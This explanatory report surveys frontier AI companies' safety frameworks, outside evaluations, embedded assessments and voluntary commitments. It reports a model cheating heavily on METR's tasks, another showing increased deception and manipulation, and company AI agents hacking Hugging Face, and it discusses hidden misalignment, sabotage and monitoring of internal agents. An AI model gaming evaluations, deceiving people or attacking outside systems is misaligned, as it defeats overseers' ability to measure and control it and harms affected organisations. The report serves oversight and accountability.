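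OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and Astra is the first of its models to cross the higher level, "Critical". In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, when the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced tighter security for the company's research systems and more monitoring of models' reasoning. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. The framework may not be the only reason for these measures, since OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

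Companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI bases its "High" biological threshold on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model might help a novice far more than a 2021 search engine could, but no more than a model that anyone can already download. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that it doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack. A fixed baseline is safer because it doesn't rise with each release.

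Even a clear threshold leaves the company to decide when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises not to release a "High" model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for meeting that standard, but the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company still did not specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

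Some companies now have a second document that covers their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked risk in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

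### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, includes filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and security measures against theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

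Williams and Freund trace an exception to this promise through the footnotes. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also have to make a case for regulation to the US government. From then on, the pledge to pause depended on what competitors did, but many readers took it to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

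### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Besides the worry about falling behind less careful rivals, it gave two practical reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. When models approached a threshold, tests could not settle whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but an uncertain result was not persuasive. Second, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

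Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
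| Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons (CB-2) | Extend those safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same, even for well-funded teams of specialists |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in public reports | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
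| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming | Neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column is much more demanding. For automated research, a developer would have to show that even its chief executive could not get around the rules on using its models. It would also probably need security roughly at RAND's SL4, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to that level unilaterally. It now promises to keep its existing protections and to campaign for the column's remaining measures.

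Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the weaker commitments. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must explain in each report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report also needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company.

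The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic built an automated system and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports. Deadlines make it easy to see when Anthropic misses a goal, but it can still change or drop one.

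### Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for misalignment if people rely on it heavily, if it has extensive access to sensitive systems, and if it is capable enough of acting independently and covertly that serious sabotage is plausible. A model can meet these conditions without having misbehaved. Not requiring misbehaviour is sensible, given how hard it is to prove good behaviour by testing. The threshold also directs attention to internal use, because a model working inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

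Past that threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not commit such sabotage. The argument can be simple at first, for example that the model is not skilled enough to sabotage anything unnoticed. As models improve, the developer will need several kinds of evidence: limits on what the models can access, human review of their code, monitoring, and tests showing that the models don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic chose this approach over a fixed list of safeguards, which it had come to consider too rigid.

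Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates such an argument. One of its eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe. The company supports the claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. But if models had become good at hiding their motives, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

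Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide whether the arguments of all frontier developers are strong, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment about its own reports.

### Promises that depend on competitors

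Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, its term for those that have passed the automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then wait until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

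Anthropic also makes a weaker promise that applies more widely. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models, and only one of the rivals is careful. The first promise to delay doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic might have to copy a safeguard from the careful rival, but could keep developing its model in the meantime. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to pause in this kind of race, where competitive pressure is at its worst.

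The conditions for these promises are also hard to meet, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals' models and safeguards. Much of that information is confidential, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack it. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision entirely to its own judgment.

### Did Anthropic drop its central pledge?

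Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, agrees that its biggest change is the retreat from an implied promise to pause.

Williams and Freund also viewed the change rather negatively at first. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause might have persuaded governments that the danger was real. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but carries on would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything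 like Risk Reports in return.

But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Dropping the pledge openly at least lets outsiders judge what the company will do. The two authors still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain level of capability.

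The critics have a stronger case on trust than on safety. The exception had already allowed Anthropic to continue in most of the situations where a pause would have hurt it, so the practical loss to safety is probably smaller than it looks. But Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had, so they have reason to read its new promises more carefully. Its chief executive has since made another informal promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause but writes that if the company ever stopped believing AI can be built safely, "we would stop". The policy contains no test for deciding when that point has come.

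### How firm are the promises of outside testing?

Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will include evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether outside tests are needed, who should run them and on which models. A report with no outside tests could comply if Anthropic judged none appropriate.

Anthropic's promises about outside review, in which experts check its reasoning and evidence, are similarly qualified. The company will "usually" seek feedback on a draft from trusted outsiders, and will "work toward a practice" of full public review. A review becomes compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or the trust decide whether that is the case.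 Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

Even a compulsory review can come after a model's release. Anthropic sends the Risk Report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, then asks for their comments within 30 days. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule instead of accompanying each new model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the risks, but it can write that analysis itself. The policy therefore contains no firm promise that anyone outside the company will test a model before its release.

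Anthropic can also change the policy. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, but the company can wait until the day the new version takes effect to publish it. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some revisions, such as the new powers for the trust, made it stricter. Others narrowed it. For instance, Anthropic previously had to share completely unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

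### A threshold reached in November 2026

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had met the policy's most demanding threshold, the one for automated research, for the first time. The disclosure was in a filing for its stock market listing.

A company can meet this threshold either by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling its rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer would have to achieve in one year. The faster trend must also seem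 likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic reported in August that its progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the confidential version of the report. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared with 81 times at a factor of two, and nobody can measure that difference reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

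Anthropic based its November decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Relying on forecasts makes sense here, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

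Before February, Anthropic's policy would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The current policy requires the company to pursue the security, logging and alignment work in its own plan and report on its progress, but not to pause. Making the strong argument for safety remains a recommendation to the industry. The next Risk Report is due by about February 2027. An outside review will be compulsory for the first time if that report covers a model that Anthropic considers highly capable and leaves out as much evidence as METR had to leave out.

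## Who tests from outside, and what do they get to see?

Outside testing before release is already common, even where a company's policy doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI had nine outside groups test GPT-5 in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which surveys AI companies about their safety practices. Five prominent ones divided the work roughly by type of risk. SecureBio tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, sabotage work, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. The two government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

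These roles can change from model to model. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September and looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation.

### A usual engagement

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 in the summer of 2026 is fairly typical. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with a few tests of its own. It then drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

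Relying on the developer's figures saves time, but it makes the outside check less independent. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on those figures. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

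METR considered none of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but an outsider who doubted OpenAI's scores could not have confirmed it from METR's measurements.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

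### How long and how deep

The Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers models from 2025, shows how much the terms vary.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Access given | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure | Pre-release versions through an API | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
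| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over two weeks, up to three | Early and final versions, including one without refusal training or filters | OpenAI must approve findings from before release; evaluators may freely publish tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over three weeks, up to five | A preview version with filters off | Google DeepMind's own experts rate the severity of the results and write the reports |
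| xAI, Grok 4 | Over five weeks | A version without refusal training or filters | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | A version without refusal training or filters, with no limit on queries | Evaluators may publish freely after release |

The institute lists no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

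xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they did with the time. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators either. None of the five companies described letting outsiders examine a model's activations, which an evaluator would need in order to use probes, although the EU's code of practice gives this as an example of adequate access.

OpenAI's outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after its employees were already using the model widely, which was too late to guard against harm that could begin inside the company. xAI and Z.ai said that their outside tests finished before broad internal use.

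Outside testers do not seem to have been given much more time since then. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and later ten with Opus 5.5, each shorter than the longest access period OpenAI reported in 2025.

### METR's pilot with four developers

Even with more time, tests of a single model through an API reveal little about how a company uses its models internally. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot that instead assessed whole companies for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about what they could do, how well aligned they were and how the company controlled them. METR gave each company a private report and, in May, published a joint report of more than 300 pages.

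The companies answered a detailed questionnaire designed by METR, which brought out information they had not published. METR could also test some of the most advanced models the companies were using internally. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this breadth and depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR also thinks that assessing a company regularly is a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing each public release separately. Assessors doing regular reviews would at least have had a reason to ask about the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face that July.

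The four companies let METR publish the joint report without their approval, a clear improvement on the usual terms. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where evidence is missing.

### What an embedded assessment involves

An embedded assessment goes further. Evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access to its systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers should begin hosting such assessments now. The paper sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make.

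| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| Sources of information | Internal systems; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| Duration | A fixed period; until the evaluators have answered agreed questions; continuous | Continuous |
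| Timing | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| Publication | Nothing; a statement that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
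| Escalation of serious concerns | No procedure; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The main benefit is deeper access. An evaluator who can question the engineers, read the incident records and test the real system is more likely to notice that a written procedure doesn't match what people do. Evaluators can also follow up a surprising result immediately. If they find a weakness early, the company may be able to fix it before it causes an incident. If an incident does happen, investigators who already have laptops, contracts and some knowledge of the systems can start sooner.

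Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can be more secure than remote access. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that work over the internet, and a thief could use them too. In August, for example, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. On site, a company can provide its own computers and stop evaluators from taking copies home.

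But evaluators who work in the company's offices also learn more that would interest a competitor, sometimes by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from work unrelated to the evaluation and making them wait before they can join a rival. The company's own employees can often join a rival immediately, so an evaluator who has to wait might be less of a risk than they are.

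Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator may find that a safeguard the company has praised in public doesn't work, and a court could later demand the evaluator's records. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, only companies that invite evaluators in take on this risk. This is the same collective-action problem that discourages longer testing.

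Embedded assessments also take up staff time on both sides, and few organisations are qualified to do them. Shorter visits would take less time, but a company may give its agents new tools or change how it monitors them soon after the evaluators leave. Charnock and colleagues therefore think the pace of AI progress already justifies a continuous presence. Shorter, repeated reviews would be a stopgap where evaluators are scarce.

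In some other industries, inspectors stay on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. These inspectors work for public authorities, whereas an AI company can currently decide whether to invite evaluators and on what terms.

### What outsiders have done so far

In the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

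The second was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. They could not question the research model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 worth of API credits. OpenAI also limited the investigation to a period ending on 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own report to learn what the company did in the days after the attack.

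Since then, the heads of both companies have promised more. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman later promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which does not commit them to hosting anyone.

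OpenAI has hosted at least one further assessment. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in October. In both this exercise and the one at Anthropic in March, the testers found previously unknown weaknesses.

The longest project was at Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and saw staff surveys and data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but different ways of analysing the benchmarks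 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

All four projects had an end date. As of 5 November, METR's list of published work included no continuous assessment at either company and no quarterly reports from such an assessment. Another evaluator could have started one without announcing it. But the companies have publicly hosted outsiders for a few weeks at a time, and there is no public evidence yet that Anthropic will do so permanently.

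### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need the companies' money soon. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for its assessments or model evaluations.

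METR does, however, accept free use of the companies' models. The $400,000 bill for the Hugging Face analysis shows how valuable that could be. If a developer withdrew free use, METR's research would become more expensive, and if it withdrew early access, METR could no longer test its models before release. METR would survive either, but it has some reason to care how the companies react.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside testers for their time. Paying for work is normal, and a small evaluator may not be able to operate without it. But when the company also keeps the testers' names secret and writes the final report, outsiders can't judge whether the money influenced the results. CAISI and UK AISI receive public money, but they too have depended on developers' cooperation for access before release.

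In voluntary testing, the developer also chooses the evaluator. It can invite an organisation whose methods it likes, choose a convenient time, or decline to repeat an assessment that went badly. Even under Illinois' new law, which requires annual audits, the developer will hire the auditor.

Evaluators can avoid this by testing models after release without the developer's involvement. METR did so for three of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series. No developer could edit those reports, but the tests came too late to affect the models' release. METR also could not see how the companies used the models internally. For now, outsiders usually have to give up some independence to get deeper access.

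Evaluators with continuous access might spend years in the same office and become too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues recommend rotating evaluators or, if there are too few to rotate, having their colleagues based elsewhere review the findings.

### Who can redact, and what happens in a dispute

Developers have legitimate reasons to remove some details from a report, such as those that would help hackers. But it is hard to allow this without also letting them remove embarrassing findings.

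Disclosure terms varied widely during 2026. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. For the 11-week assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, even though they still can't check the conclusions themselves.

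Amodei has proposed a narrower rule for embedded evaluators. Anthropic could remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, probably including the evidence Anthropic had METR leave out of the 11-week assessment. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would also state whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

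Evaluators have used their freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it.

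METR was milder in its review of the August report, but there too it publicly disagreed with Anthropic, over whether the models were still clearly below the automated research threshold. These reviews are good evidence that METR can criticise a company that gives it access, but not that the company has to respond. METR's public account of its March assessment at Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused to fix a problem. Anthropic chose to act quickly on some serious findings.

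Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be responsible for the response, and the developer to publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. If the problem remained serious, the evaluator could take it to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would eventually add a government body to handle the worst unresolved cases, but expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. A developer that fears being reported to a regulator may not invite the evaluator.

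## Have the companies kept their testing promises?

Outsiders can easily check some of the companies' promises, such as whether a company has published a safety framework and whether it released a system card with the model. Anyone who reads the card can also see which tests it reports and which outside groups it names. But readers can't see whether the company left out a bad result, or how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities.

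### Scores for the White House and Seoul promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a scoring rubric to grade companies on their 2023 promises, which include testing before release. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

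A low score, such as Apple's 13%, may mean that a company disclosed little rather than that it did little, because the study found that public information leaves it highly uncertain what companies have done. The promises are also often vague. A company that promised to test its models could test them for an afternoon or for six months and claim either way to have kept its word. According to the study, the design was also flawed, because companies made their promises to the White House but nobody set up a way to monitor progress or report it to the public.

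The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. By METR's count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not kept it by December 2025. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found frameworks at five of the nine companies it covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found none at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai.

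The Seoul signatories also promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement. These changes are hard to call breaches of the Seoul promise, because each company can move its own thresholds and so can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first.

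### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven independent experts then graded the companies from A to F, each covering the areas they knew best and choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

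The grade for risk assessment is more useful than the overall grade for judging whether companies keep their testing promises, because it concerns the tests they ran on their flagship models. The overall grade is a poor measure of this because it also covers matters such as user privacy, military work and whistleblowing. The table also counts how many of five kinds of risk each company reported testing for: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment and manipulation.

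| Company and model | Framework | Risks tested, out of five | Outside testers named | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 5 | UK AISI | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 4 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 5 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ | C (2.01) |
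| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | 4 | Eight, including Apollo Research and Irregular | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | 0 | None | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | 0 | None | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | 4 | None | D- | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | 0 | None | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | 0 | None | F | F (0.33) |

The scores are out of 4.3, and small differences in letter grade mean little. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

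xAI was less thorough than OpenAI and Meta, though counting the kinds of risk each covered makes them look equal. The results that the institute cites from xAI's card for Grok 4.1 fill about three pages, while those from Meta's report on Muse Spark fill more than 50. xAI reported in its card that deception and manipulation had both increased, but didn't assign the model a risk level under its own framework, so readers can't tell whether the company thought the increase mattered.

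### Thin and missing reports

Some companies have become more open about outside testing since the models of 2025, while others have become less open. The institute had listed no outside tests of Meta's Llama 4, but Meta named eight groups that tested Muse Spark. The groups' safety tests were finished before Meta's staff were using the model widely. Google DeepMind, which did not name its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, has now done so. xAI had reported more than five weeks of outside access to Grok 4, but its model card for Grok 4.1 mentions no outside testers. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5.

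Outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after OpenAI had begun using the model broadly within the company, as happened with GPT-5. This doesn't break the company's promise to the White House, which covers only testing before release.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no results for any of the five risks. None of them answered the institute's survey, and neither did xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, so the institute had no explanation from these companies. China has no binding national rule on testing for frontier risks, and the institute suggests, as a partial explanation, that companies there may make fewer voluntary promises because the government expects different things of them. That is a fair point about DeepSeek, but it doesn't excuse Z.ai, which made a promise at Seoul, and it doesn't apply to Mistral, which is French.

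The leading companies' reports have smaller gaps. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. The company also changed the new model after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 lists uplift trials as part of the company's general process, but Anthropic ran none on that model. It had run two on the previous model, Opus 4.6. Relying on those trials is reasonable if the two models are similar, but the general description is not a promise to run trials on every model.

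None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial of its flagship model or an independent review of its safety evaluations. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to such an independent review, but they cover only parts of those reports.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short:

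- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had allowed better elicitation.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
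- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. It said its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is surely true of the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because testing without them could have made the models look safer than they were. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it had recorded the gaps in an internal report. But outsiders would have had little chance of finding out about the gaps if the company had not admitted them.

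Anthropic responded to three of the four cases by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the passage about autonomy tests, and added a note on the safety margin. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it began to track such gaps systematically. The longer interval is defensible, since rushed tests are often bad, but Anthropic itself decided that the deadline was too short after missing it.

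Self-reporting also makes a company that admits four minor breaches look worse than one that admits none, even if the second has never checked. Other developers face no pressure to publish a similar list, and the honest ones have some reason not to. Employees can partly make up for this if they can raise problems safely. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff more channels for reporting suspected breaches of the policy, including an informal way to ask about them.

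Promises are much easier to check when they specify which document a company will produce and when. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

### A disputed release in California

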